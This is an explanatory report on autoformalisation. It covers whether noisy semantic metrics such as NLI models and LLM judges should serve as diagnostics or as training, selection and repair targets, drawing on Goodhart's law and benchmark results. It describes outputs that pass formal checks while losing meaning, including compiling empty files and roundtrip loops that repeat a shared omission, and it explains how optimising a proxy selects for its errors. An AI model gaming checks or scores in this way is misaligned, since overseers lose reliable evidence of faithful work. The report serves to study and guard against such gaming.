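# Why a noisy measure of meaning should be used to diagnose an AI system and not as its training or repair target

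## What is the difference between a diagnostic and a target?

Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of ordinary language into logic or code that a machine can check. It has been applied to mathematical theorems, system requirements and statutes, and large language models now usually do the translating. A program can settle whether the resulting formula is well-formed, but not whether it means what the source text means, so developers estimate that with learned models, which make mistakes. A developer can adjust the system to score better on this estimate, or use the estimate only to find out how well the system works. The choice matters because adjusting the system to improve its score can make the estimate less trustworthy.

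Suppose a traffic code requires a driver to stop at a red light unless a police officer waves the driver through. A language model translates the rule into a formula that means "if the light is red, the driver stops", which omits the exception. A syntax checker accepts the formula because the brackets balance and every symbol belongs to the agreed vocabulary. In a stricter test, the model translates the formula back into English, working from the formula alone, and produces "a driver facing a red light must stop". It then translates that sentence into logic afresh and gets the same formula, and a logic solver confirms that the two formulas are equivalent. The formula passes every formal check even though it makes it illegal for a driver to go through a red light when a police officer waves them on.

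The example is invented, but the round trip is a real technique. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests it on rules from Texas statutes and lists this failure among its limits. If the first translation drops a condition and the last one repeats the omission, the equivalence check passes even though both formulas are wrong.

The developers of such a system want faithfulness, which is agreement between an output and the intended meaning of its source. They can't compute faithfulness directly, so they use proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for it. One proxy is a formal check, a test that a program decides by fixed rules, such as type-checking or logical equivalence. An output that passes the check has formal consistency. A second proxy is a semantic metric, a learned estimate of whether two texts, or a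 text and a formula, mean the same thing.

The solver in the example would typically be an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which determines whether any situation could make a set of logical formulas all true. To compare two formulas, a program gives the solver the statement that they differ. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the formulas are equivalent. If it returns "satisfiable", it can also supply a counterexample. Given the correct traffic formula and the truncated one, a solver would find the case in which an officer waves a car through a red light, which the correct formula permits and the truncated one forbids. But nobody has the correct formula, since producing it was the purpose of the exercise, and a solver cannot compare a formula with an English sentence.

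Natural language inference (NLI) works on the English directly. An NLI model learns from labelled pairs of sentences to estimate the probabilities that one text entails, contradicts or leaves open another. To test whether two texts mean the same thing, a developer runs the model in both directions. The shortened rule, that a driver facing a red light must stop, entails the original, but the original does not entail the shortened rule because it leaves some drivers free to go. A good NLI model would therefore find entailment in only one direction, which would reveal the missing exception. A weaker model might return a high probability of entailment both ways because the two sentences share most of their words, and Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that bias in the kind of model they used.

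An LLM judge is a language model that grades another system's output. The developer writes a prompt containing the source, the output and grading instructions, and the judge returns a score, a verdict or a written explanation. It is more flexible than an NLI model because it can compare a rule with a formula as well as with a sentence, and it can describe what went wrong. But its verdicts can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

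### When a signal counts as a target

A signal is a target if developers, or the programs they write, change a system to score well on it, whether by training, selection, feedback or a stopping rule. A diagnostic is measured and reported but does not influence the output it measures. The distinction depends only on this influence, not on the signal's name or accuracy. A practical test is to imagine replacing every value of the signal with a random number. If the system's outputs would stay the same, the signal is a diagnostic.

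A measure can influence a system in four ways, the most thorough of which is as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model's internal parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) uses a semantic metric as the reward. An NLI classifier estimates the probability that a document entails the model's finished summary, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability. A further term penalises the model for departing from its original behaviour, to prevent "degenerate solutions" and keep it able to summarise. Formal checks can also serve as rewards, as in the training of the theorem-proving model DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which used feedback from a proof assistant. After training ends, the reward still affects the model's outputs,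 including those that are never scored.

Selection leaves the model unchanged. The system generates several candidates, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. A 2024 method by Zenan Li and colleagues, which Amrollahi and colleagues review, generates several formalisations of a mathematical statement and picks one partly by how closely its back-translation resembles the original. Filtering out low-scoring outputs is also selection, even if the filter handles one output at a time.

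A signal can also enter a prompt as words. A repair loop checks an output, revises it if the check fails, and repeats. The revision usually uses a prompt that describes the failure. Logic-LM, in which a language model writes formulas for a solver, passes the solver's error messages back to the model. In Amrollahi and colleagues' system, an LLM judge receives the original rule, both formulas and the back-translation, identifies the step that first lost meaning, and explains the mismatch. The program then pastes the explanation into the next prompt. They call this step "diagnosis", which fits the everyday sense of the word, but the judge's explanation is a target under the definition above because the next output depends on it.

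If a loop runs until a score clears a threshold, the score influences the output even if the model never receives it. One comparison condition in the Texas experiment isolates this effect. Whenever the solver found a difference between the two formulas, the program discarded everything and started again from the original rule, up to three times, stopping at the first attempt that passed. The model got no information about what had failed, but the solver's result still determined which attempt was kept. In effect, the program was selecting among candidates produced one after another.

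The same number can be a diagnostic or a target. Amrollahi and colleagues computed the probability that the original rule and its back-translation entail each other, but they used it only for analysis, not in their repair loop. In the summarisation work, the same kind of probability was the reward. The NLI model is equally accurate in both settings at the outset, but a high score has to be interpreted differently. When the score is a diagnostic, it is high either because the output kept the meaning or because the metric happened to be wrong. If it is a target, it can also be high because the system has moved towards outputs that the metric overrates.

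*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) makes a similar distinction in different terms. It calls any assignment of numbers to the states of a system a "measure", and uses "metric" only for a measure that people use to make decisions. This report uses the term "semantic metric" whether the metric serves as a diagnostic or a target.

### Goodhart's law

The worry about turning a measurement into a target is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks wanted a quantity they could manage in order to control inflation. Each tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Some of that was to be expected after an oil shock and a property bust,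 but as Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

Goodhart stated his law in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia lists that paper as the first reference to it. The law is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". Goodhart later called it a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

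The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was following Keith Hoskin, who had reformulated the law a year earlier. Her version is more succinct and more general than Goodhart's, as McIntyre (2000) notes.

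Strathern's version is also less precise than Goodhart's. Goodhart wrote that a relationship between two quantities will tend to fail under pressure, while Strathern wrote, without a hedge, that a single measure goes bad once it becomes a target, however lightly anyone pushes on it. Goodhart's wording is more useful for semantic metrics because it suggests an experiment. A researcher can measure how well a metric's scores agree with careful human judgement on ordinary outputs, then compare that with the agreement on outputs from a system that has optimised the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant similarly define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They add that the importance of the effect depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy.

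Goodhart's original explanation does not directly apply to translation systems, because it depends on people responding to the target. In banking, financial institutions invent new kinds of asset, and the old relationship between money and income breaks down. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, apply the same idea to predictive models such as those lenders use for credit scoring. In their analysis, a statistician builds a model on honest data and publishes it, and the people it will score then alter their details, at some cost to themselves, to get a better prediction. The more weight the model puts on a detail, the more people gain by altering it. A repair loop for traffic rules involves nobody with that incentive. If a semantic metric degrades there, the cause must be one that doesn't require anyone to cheat. Manheim and Garrabrant describe such a cause,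 which is that choosing outputs by an imperfect score also selects for the score's errors. Goodhart's law alone is therefore a reason to check a system for this problem, but only weak evidence that the system has it.

### Two forms of the thesis

The strong version of the argument for holding a semantic metric back is that developers should never optimise a noisy one by any of the four routes. The weaker version is only that they should leave at least one such metric unoptimised, whatever else they optimise, so that they can still measure whether the outputs keep their meaning.

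Amrollahi and colleagues explain their design in terms that sound like the strong form. They write that keeping NLI scores for later analysis "avoids optimizing for a noisy proxy while still providing a meaningful signal". Their practice is closer to the weaker form, because their loop includes an LLM judge, which is also a fallible estimator of meaning. In their conclusion, they also suggest that future systems could bring NLI into the loop.

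Neither form is an objection to optimising the formal check. A solver determines exactly whether two formulas are equivalent, and optimising for equivalence doesn't make its verdict less reliable. But equivalence is only a proxy for faithfulness to the rule. A loop that optimises for equivalence can settle on two equivalent formulas that both misstate the rule, as in the traffic example, and repeating the check will never reveal the error.

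A single sound experiment could disprove the strong form as a universal rule. It would have to show that optimising a semantic metric made a system's outputs more faithful, as judged by people or by a test the system had not optimised. Theory gives reason to expect such results. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that the outcome depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed and how they relate to the goal. Under some conditions, continually increasing the proxy drives the goal to its minimum, but in the case they call benign, the goal keeps rising with the proxy.

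Even in the benign case, the correlation between proxy and goal disappears among the highest-scoring outputs. Optimising the proxy was still worth doing, which counts against the strong form. But afterwards the score is almost no help in telling which of these outputs are better, and a developer's need for a different instrument to compare them lends some support to the weaker form.

The weaker form would fail if held-out metrics added no information to what the optimised signals already provided, or if that information were worth less than the improvement developers gave up by holding a metric back. A team with only one semantic metric gives up the most, because it has to choose between using the metric to improve the translations and using it to find out how good they are.

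## What do formal checks and semantic metrics each miss?

The usefulness of a semantic metric, as a target or as a diagnostic, depends on which errors the formal checks miss and which the metric itself misses. Most of the measurements come from mathematics, where the usual formal language is Lean, a proof assistant. People write statements and proofs in Lean as code, and a program checks that each proof establishes its statement. A large shared library called Mathlib supplies the definitions. Lean checks proofs very reliably, but a person or a model still has to choose the statement.

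### Formal checks, from weakest to strongest

The weakest check is whether the code compiles. Lean confirms that every symbol exists and that every expression has the right type, which rules out errors such as adding a number to a theorem. Code can pass this check while preserving very little of the intended meaning. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a pipeline that counted a formalisation as a success if it compiled. In the first run, all five formalisations were empty files. The developers then required at least one real declaration, but each new check they added let a subtler failure through. In the last of these, the file's definitions were faithful but it stated only half of the theorem.

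*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives a more typical example of a dropped hypothesis. A textbook exercise asks for a proof that a non-empty set of real matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. An AI agent translated this into Lean almost word for word, and the result compiled. But Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the Lean statement without containing the identity. The translation lost the textbook's unstated assumption that the matrices are invertible, yet one of the three human reviewers gave it ten out of ten.

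The same agent also produced a vacuous condition. The source required a function to send every loop in a region to a loop that can shrink to a point. The Lean version required only that, for every loop, some shrinkable loop exists. This condition always holds, because a loop that stays at one point is shrinkable.

Zhang and colleagues measured how common such errors are by running eight systems on 227 statements from four university textbooks. They accepted an output if it compiled and two LLM judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, both graded it at least nine out of ten for faithfulness. One system was an agent that could search Mathlib and read the compiler's error messages. Its outputs compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% also passed both judges. Human reviewers checked every rejection and confirmed that 23.8 points of this 29.5-point gap were real translation errors. The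 other seven systems had gaps of 1.3 to 21.2 points. *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* (2026) reports a gap of 39.6 points for another formaliser, but notes that the gap can be larger when a system's outputs compile more often.

Zhang and colleagues also switched the agent's tools on and off. With no tools, 54 outputs compiled and the judges accepted 45 of them. With compiler feedback alone, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. Feedback improved faithfulness more than any other tool, so optimising the formal check was worthwhile. But the judges also rejected 76 compiling outputs as unfaithful, up from 9. The accepted share of compiling outputs fell from 83% to 63%, so compiling became weaker evidence of faithfulness.

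A more demanding check is to run an automatic prover on the statement. This catches a dropped hypothesis if the statement becomes false without it. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, use the theorem that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set attains its maximum. Without "non-empty", the theorem is false because an empty set has no point where the function could attain a maximum, so the prover fails. But if the translator swaps two quantifiers, "some point has a value at least as high as every other" becomes "for every point, some point has a value at least as high". This is trivially true, since each point can serve as its own answer, so the prover immediately succeeds despite the translation error.

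Mohammad and Sheikh tested type-checking and provability on DriftBench, a set of more than 2,100 pairs in which they used fixed rules to introduce errors into Lean statements. Type-checking flagged 11.4% of the wrong statements and provability flagged 41.2%. They also wrongly flagged 2% and 3% of the correct statements, respectively. (The abstract mistakenly attributes the 41.2% to type-checking.) A failed proof is also hard to interpret, because the statement may be true but too difficult for the prover.

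If an expert has already written a trusted formalisation, a program can try to prove that the candidate and this reference each imply the other. This check can accept a candidate that is about something else entirely. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq* that "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are logically equivalent in Lean. Mathlib contains proofs of both, and a true statement follows from any assumption, so a prover can ignore the assumption and prove each conclusion directly. A better prover makes the problem worse because it can do this for more pairs. An earlier checker called BEq+ restricts the proof methods to prevent this, but it still accepted 54 of 100 non-equivalent pairs that Li and colleagues assembled to expose such failures. On ordinary pairs, though, about 96% of its acceptances were right.

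The reference can also be wrong. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, give an example from ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate theorems, where the textbook's result covers real and complex vector spaces but the benchmark's formalisation covers only complex ones. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ReForm*, found semantic errors in 38.5% of ProofNet's human-written formalisations and in 16.4% of those in miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems. A comparison with a faulty reference rejects faithful candidates and accepts those that repeat the fault.

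A round trip from formula to ordinary language and back needs no reference, but comparing the two formulas misses any omission they share, as with the red-light rule. If the source is ambiguous, the comparison also can't show whether the first translation used the intended reading.

### How accurate are semantic metrics?

A semantic metric uses the source text, so it can catch errors that comparing formulas cannot. But it can also respond to the wrong features of the text, such as shared words, which can mislead an NLI model. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested for this bias in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). "The lawyer beside the driver laughed" does not entail "the driver laughed", but models that scored well on ordinary tests failed on most pairs of this type.

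To compare a statement directly with Lean code, researchers now mostly use LLM judges and alignment scorers, which are models fine-tuned for this task. Chen and colleagues built the ConsistencyCheck benchmark to test how reliable they are. It has 859 pairs of a problem and a Lean statement, each judged by experts on whether the statement keeps the problem's meaning. Seven models agreed with the experts on 77.2% to 85.8% of the pairs.

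Those figures do not show how much the models differ in the kind of mistake they make. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most accurate, accepted 96.9% of the correct statements, but 15.6% of the statements it accepted were wrong. The published figures imply a false acceptance rate (the share of wrong statements accepted as correct) of roughly a third for Gemini-2.5-Pro and a little under a fifth for GPT-5. GPT-5 was less accurate only because it rejected more correct statements, so it would be the better choice for a developer whose main concern is catching errors.

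A judge's mistakes on individual statements can also cancel out in an average. Chen and colleagues had people check the output of ReForm-8B, an autoformaliser they had trained partly on a judge's verdicts. The human checkers found 86.1% of its miniF2F statements and 69.4% of its ProofNet statements correct, while a separate LLM judge had put the figures at 87.7% and 65.6%. Evidently, a judge that is wrong about one statement in six can still give a fair estimate of a system's overall quality.

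Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) tested judges on harder material in *MathAtlas*, a collection of about 52,000 theorems, definitions and other items from 103 graduate textbooks. For a smaller benchmark, MA-Align, they took 200 statements and definitions from the collection, had the model gpt-oss-120b translate them, and kept only translations that compiled. Annotators labelled each translation as aligned or misaligned with its source. The researchers chose the items to even out the two labels, so guessing would score near 50%. The table gives the accuracy of four judges, in per cent. CriticLean is a trained alignment scorer that comes in two sizes.

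| Judge | ConsistencyCheck | MA-Align, definitions | MA-Align, statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticLean 14B | 81.7 | 68 | 56 |
| CriticLean 32B | 82.6 | 80 | 75 |
| gpt-oss-120b, with Chen and colleagues' prompt | 84.9 | 76 | 61 |
| GPT-5.2, with a prompt tuned on MathAtlas | 82.1 | 86 | 80 |

The four judges score almost the same on ConsistencyCheck, but their scores on MA-Align's statements are up to 24 points apart. The smaller CriticLean falls from 81.7% to 56%, which is close to guessing. GPT-5.2 probably benefited from a prompt that contained examples from MathAtlas, and a gap of a few points means little with only 200 items, but CriticLean's fall is far too large to be chance. A developer who picked a judge by its ConsistencyCheck score could end up with one that is nearly useless on graduate mathematics.

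Each of the 460 items in FaithAlign, a benchmark by Feng and colleagues, contains a statement, its Lean translation, the relevant textbook passages and any assumptions the textbook leaves unstated. The model has to link each phrase to the matching piece of code and mark the link as faithful or unfaithful, rather than only give an overall verdict. Four experts spent about eight person-months on the reference annotations, which contain 4,982 links.

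GPT-6 Astra's links implied the right overall verdict 93.1% of the time (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful items). So the strongest recent models are very good at telling whether something is wrong, at least when people have collected the context for them, but much worse at identifying what is wrong. Astra's F1 score for defects, which combines the share of defects it found with the share of its reported defects that were real, was 47.8%. It found every defect in only 34.3% of the faulty items, and in 4.5% of those with two or more. Missing some defects hardly matters if the judge is only counting bad translations. It matters a great deal in a repair loop, which may fix the fault that the judge describes and leave another in place.

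Feng and colleagues also withheld the textbook context from some items, so that the right answer for 85 of them was "cannot tell". Astra recognised only 28.2% of these. For 52 of the 85, it gave a definite verdict in all three runs, even though it had judged both possible readings correctly when the researchers spelled them out. Some sources have no obvious faithful translation. *Sage* (2026), which describes a system that corrects errors of meaning in formalisations, notes that a question asking the reader to find an object must be turned into a claim before Lean can verify it.

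### A good translator makes the judge look worse

The two-judge criterion of Zhang and colleagues usually agreed with human reviewers, matching the majority of three on 54 of 59 randomly sampled outputs from a system called Aristotle. The reviewers confirmed 44 of its 46 acceptances but only 10 of its 13 rejections. The human labels can also be wrong. A later check in Lean showed that one of the 44 confirmed translations contained an extra assumption, which both judges and two of the reviewers had missed.

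The false rejections became a problem when the translator improved. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade translations by two models released after it, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 outputs that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed these rejections, with access to Lean, and found translation errors in only four. This result calls for some caution because Opus was partly reviewing its own work. But Lean also proved that nine pairs of statements were equivalent, although GPT-5.2 had graded the statements in each pair differently, and that evidence doesn't depend on any reviewer.

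The explanation is simple arithmetic. Let *e* be the share of compiling outputs that are wrong, *f* the share of faithful outputs that the judge rejects, and *m* its false acceptance rate. Then the share of rejections that are real errors is

*e*(1 − *m*) / [*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*].

Suppose *f* and *m* are both 10%, so the judge rejects 10% of correct translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of the outputs are wrong, 79% of the rejections are real errors. If only 1% are wrong, 8% of the rejections are real errors, even though the judge's error rates haven't changed. A repair loop that acted on every rejection would then mostly rewrite correct translations.

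### Random, fixed and systematic errors

All of a judge's errors lower its accuracy equally, but developers can't address them all in the same way. Random errors change from one query to the next, so asking several times and taking the majority answer removes most of them. Fixed errors recur whenever the judge sees a particular item. Systematic errors affect every output that fits a pattern, such as a style of code or a type of mistake. Retrying until the judge accepts an output exploits random errors, and training on the judge's scores can teach a system to produce whatever pattern the judge overrates.

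Separating random errors from fixed ones requires giving the same judge the same item more than once. Feng and colleagues ran each model three times on the same items. On average, a model missed nearly two thirds of the defects in FaithAlign all three times, so most misses were not random and asking again would recover few of them. Some misses came from imprecision rather than misunderstanding, since models often covered several phrases with a single link. The published ConsistencyCheck and MA-Align results give only one accuracy figure per judge, which can't separate random errors from fixed ones, but anyone could rerun these benchmarks with repeats.

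A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Gemini-2.5-Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 outputs that GPT-5.2 accepted. The researchers warn against treating this agreement as independent confirmation, because different language models tend to make the same errors.

Systematic errors show up when a benchmark groups its items by pattern. DriftBench groups them by type of mistake, and an LLM judge caught 74% of the quantifier errors and 67% of the dropped hypotheses, but only 42% of the errors where the code gave an object the wrong type. Mohammad and Sheikh made the errors by rule, so they know exactly what is wrong with each statement, but a real translator's mistakes may look different. MA-Align and ConsistencyCheck together show that the smaller CriticLean model is weak on advanced mathematics.

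Zhang and colleagues reviewed the newer models' outputs and found a pattern in GPT-5.2's false rejections. Of the 50 rejections they did not attribute to translation errors, 20 involved code that was equivalent to the expected version but written in an unusual way. In 11 more, the textbook statement was defective and GPT-5.2 penalised either a literal translation or a corrected one. Another ten were essentially identical to a translation by the other model that GPT-5.2 had accepted; in one case the two received grades of 10 and 2. Those ten look random, but a trivial difference in wording could also have changed the grade, and only grading the same text repeatedly would show which explanation is right.

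If a judge rejects a share *f* of faithful outputs and accepts a share *m* of unfaithful ones, it will accept a share *m* + (1 − *f* − *m*)*s* of the outputs that compile, where *s* is the share of those that are faithful. This rises with *s* as long as *f* and *m* add up to less than one, so even a mediocre judge ranks systems correctly if its error rates are the same for all of them. Systematic errors make those rates differ between systems. If the judge tends to reject unusual code, a translator that favours such code will have a higher *f* than its rivals and can rank below a worse translator that writes in the expected style.

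### Replacing the metric with a proof

Several groups have tried to avoid these errors by replacing the judge with a proof. Li and colleagues' method, SemantEq, addresses the problem of the two unrelated theorems about 5 and the square root of 2. It treats two statements as equivalent only if each can be transformed into the other through a chain of permitted steps. A step may rearrange the logic, rewrite part of the statement using an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from Mathlib, change the variables, or weaken the statement, for instance by dropping part of the conclusion. No step may prove the conclusion on its own. A program then checks that the finished proof follows these rules, whoever or whatever wrote it.

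On 1,303 pairs from an existing benchmark, Li and colleagues' search program accepted no non-equivalent pair and found 65.6% of the equivalent ones. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol write the proofs for another set. Under the two most permissive prompts, the model wrote compiling proofs in both directions for 43 and 45 of 104 non-equivalent pairs, so a proof of equivalence is weak evidence on its own. The audit rejected all of these proofs, and under the best prompt it certified 81.1% of the 407 equivalent pairs. Li and colleagues had revised 102 of the benchmark's labels, mostly after their tools failed to certify a pair, which inflates the share of equivalent pairs found. With the original labels, the search program found 51.4% and still accepted no non-equivalent pair.

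SemantEq needs a trusted reference, and a candidate that copies a mistake from the reference still passes. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also needs a reference but makes more use of the expert's work. For each of 178 advanced problems, a model drafts a set of "shadow" theorems that follow from the reference and together imply it. If the reference concludes both B and C from A, the shadows might be "A implies B" and "A implies C". A candidate passes only if it implies every shadow and the shadows together imply it, so one that leaves out C fails. Lean checks that each set of shadows is complete, and experts guide the revision of any incomplete set. Building the checks takes about ten minutes per problem, and they can then be reused for any number of candidates.

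The output of the best system Han and colleagues tested compiled on 61.8% of the problems and passed the shadow test on 11.2%. The shadow test agreed with expert judgement on 98.8% of the examined outputs, compared with 80.6% for BEq+ and 17.8% for compilation. Han and colleagues keep the shadow theorems secret so that developers can't optimise for them directly, so this proof-based check is also a held-out diagnostic.

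Mohammad and Sheikh try to do without a reference. A language model reads the English statement and writes "probes", statements that should or should not follow from it. The system translates the probes into Lean, and a prover tests whether the candidate has the predicted consequences. In one case, a translator had dropped the word "closed" from the theorem that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there. A probe about the function 1/*x* between 0 and 1, where the theorem fails, exposed the omission. On DriftBench this method caught 89.6% of the wrong statements, while an LLM judge with the same 3% false-alarm rate caught 63.3%. The method also agreed with experts more closely than the judge did on 384 real machine translations.

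But this still relies on a learned component, because a language model has to interpret the English to predict what should follow from it, and a bad prediction gives a bad test. Mohammad and Sheikh therefore send borderline scores to a person and recommend using the method to decide what experts should look at first, not to replace them.

In one of Mohammad and Sheikh's own cases, the source stated that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. This means that if a structure-preserving map between groups sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two elements to the same place. The translation replaced groups with monoids, whose elements need not have inverses. Every probe gave the expected result, so the method passed the translation as faithful, and only a separate comparison of types flagged the change. Mohammad and Sheikh treat the change as a difference of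 convention, arguing that the statement doesn't use inverses, but the monoid version is false. For example, the map that adds the two numbers in a pair of non-negative whole numbers sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1.

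## How does a repair loop work when the semantic metric is kept outside it?

Amrollahi and colleagues built a repair loop in which a solver decides when to stop, and they computed their semantic metric only after the loop had finished. They ran the loop with two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on 227 rules, 150 from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code. Their tables give the solver's verdicts and the metric's categories, so readers can check whether the loop preserved more meaning as it made more formulas agree.

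### Inside the loop

The loop starts by translating a rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and the English into a second formula. Each stage is a separate model call with no memory of the others, but every prompt contains the same schema, a fixed vocabulary for the domain. The traffic schema has 186 functions and predicates, such as whether a vehicle is on a given roadway at a given time. The researchers sketched the schemas by hand, had a language model extend them, and then edited the result. If a formula breaks the grammar, the model has up to five attempts to correct it.

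The solver then compares the two formulas. In the paper's tables, "UNSAT" (unsatisfiable) means they are equivalent and the rule has passed, while "SAT" means the solver found a difference. The SAT group also includes seven outcomes where the final check gave no answer.

When a rule fails, the LLM judge must check the three stages in order and stop at the first one that lost meaning. In "scoped repair", the model redoes only that stage, using the judge's explanation, and the program reruns any later stages. The cycle repeats until the formulas are equivalent, for at most three rounds.

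One traffic rule forbids driving over an unprotected fire hose on a street without the consent of the fire official in command. Claude's first formula required the vehicle not to be on a roadway with a fire hose if the operator lacked consent. The back-translation forbade driving over a hose laid on a roadway without the fire department's consent. The second formula required only that the vehicle be stopped. The solver found that the two formulas differed, and the judge picked the third stage, explaining that a stopped vehicle can still be on the roadway. Claude corrected the second formula and the rule passed.

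Amrollahi and colleagues present this as a successful repair, but it left the first formula unchanged, and that formula has its own problems. It keeps the vehicle off the whole roadway, while the statute only forbids driving over the hose. The back-translation also lacks the word "unprotected", so the formula probably omits that condition too. The judge had to compare the rule with the first formula before anything else, and it found no errors.

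The judge's explanation also specified that the second formula should have the same requirement as the first. On the first pass, agreement between the formulas is informative because the model writes the second without access to the first. But the judge has both formulas in its prompt, and its explanation can steer the second towards the first. Agreement after a third-stage repair is therefore weaker evidence that the back-translation preserved the meaning.

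### How many rules passed

Amrollahi and colleagues compared scoped repair with three alternatives that began from the same initial translations. One made no repairs. Another repaired a randomly chosen stage, which tests whether the diagnosis is useful. The third restarted from the original rule each time, which tests whether redoing only part of the work helps. The table shows how many rules ended with equivalent formulas. GPT-5.2 produced no first formula for one wildlife rule, which leaves 453 outcomes for each method.

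| Rules and model | No repair | Random stage | Start again | Diagnosed stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude (150) | 67 | 100 | 97 | 128 |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 (150) | 92 | 118 | 127 | 124 |
| Wildlife, Claude (77) | 48 | 60 | 63 | 66 |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 (76) | 51 | 59 | 65 | 60 |
| All four | 258 | 337 | 352 | 378 |

Diagnosis helped most when Claude handled the traffic rules. Diagnosed repair fixed 61 of the 83 rules that had failed and needed 7.2 model calls per repaired rule, while random choice fixed 33 and needed 12.3. With GPT-5.2, starting again worked at least as well as diagnosis. The researchers ran the whole experiment twice more, and the totals were fairly stable. However, the small lead that diagnosis had over starting again when Claude handled the wildlife rules disappeared, and with GPT-5.2 even random repair did about as well as diagnosed repair.

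GPT-5.2 got little from diagnosis because it was a poor judge. It picked the first stage in 83% of its diagnoses on the traffic rules and 97% on the wildlife rules. When the researchers removed the prompt's instruction to check the stages in order, those shares fell to 9% and 16%, and GPT-5.2 mostly picked the third stage instead. The prompt's wording had evidently determined much of the diagnosis. When Claude did the diagnosis and GPT-5.2 still translated and repaired, the number of equivalent outcomes rose from 124 to 136 on the traffic rules and from 60 to 72 on the wildlife rules.

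Better diagnosis can't repair everything. Claude's loop left 22 traffic rules unrepaired, and in about 14 of them the schema couldn't express something the rule needed. For example, one rule referred to the ends of a safety zone, but the schema offered only a general measure of distance. In about five rules, fixing one stage caused or exposed an error in the next. In about three, the repairs kept reintroducing versions of the same error.

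### What the semantic metric measured

After the loop finished, Amrollahi and colleagues compared each original rule with its back-translation using BART-large, an NLI model that is small by current standards. The model gave probabilities of entailment and contradiction in each direction. A program then checked six categories in order and assigned each pair to the first one whose condition it met. In the table, *E* is the lower of the two entailment probabilities and *C* is the higher of the two contradiction probabilities. The last two columns cover all the repair methods, including the runs in which Claude diagnosed for GPT-5.2.

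| NLI category | Condition | Formulas equivalent | Formulas not equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | *C* at least 0.6 | 6.1% | 13.2% |
| Equivalent | *E* at least 0.7, *C* below 0.2 | 42.4% | 38.4% |
| Strengthened | Rule entails back-translation (at least 0.6) but not the reverse (below 0.4) | 21.7% | 15.5% |
| Weakened | Back-translation entails rule (at least 0.6) but not the reverse (below 0.4) | 10.7% | 9.7% |
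| Related | *E* at least 0.3, *C* below 0.3 | 9.0% | 7.7% |
| Unrelated | Everything else | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Some of these names are misleading. "Strengthened" and "Weakened" look swapped, because a back-translation that follows from the rule without implying it is labeled "Strengthened" even though it asserts less than the rule. "Unrelated" is a leftover category, so it would include a pair with an entailment probability of 0.5 in one direction and 0.25 in the other, even if the two texts were plainly about the same thing.

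Amrollahi and colleagues count Contradiction and Unrelated as drift, and the other four categories as no drift. This definition would not catch the missing exception in the invented red-light rule. The shortened rule entails the original, but the original does not entail the shortened rule, so a good NLI model would label the pair Weakened, which does not count as drift.

Amrollahi and colleagues kept NLI out of the loop so that it could serve as an independent check on whether meaning survives when the formulas agree. They also did so because the thresholds in the table are somewhat arbitrary, and with NLI outside the loop these affect "only the granularity of the analysis, not the behavior of the system". The thresholds still affect the reported drift rates, since moving the contradiction threshold would change how many outcomes count as drift.

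### Did equivalent formulas keep more of the meaning?

Across all the repair methods, NLI flagged drift in 16.2% of the equivalent outcomes and 28.7% of the rest. Nearly every rule appears seven times among these 1,585 outcomes, so they provide much less independent evidence than 1,585 separate rules would. With diagnosed repair alone, the drift rate was 1.4 to 2.5 times as high among the rules that failed as among those that succeeded, depending on the model and the domain. The gap was similar before any repair (15.1% against 24.1%), so the loop did not create it by leaving the hardest rules unsolved.

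Both of these signals are automatic, so Amrollahi and colleagues also ran a small human check. One of them compared 25 rules from the Claude runs with their first formulas, without seeing the solver's verdicts. The formula was faithful for 13 of the 14 rules that had passed and for 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four formulas each had one detail wrong, such as a bound or a qualifier, but none badly distorted its rule. The gap is in the same direction as in the NLI result, but a gap at least this large in that direction would occur about one time in five even if the verdicts were unrelated to faithfulness.

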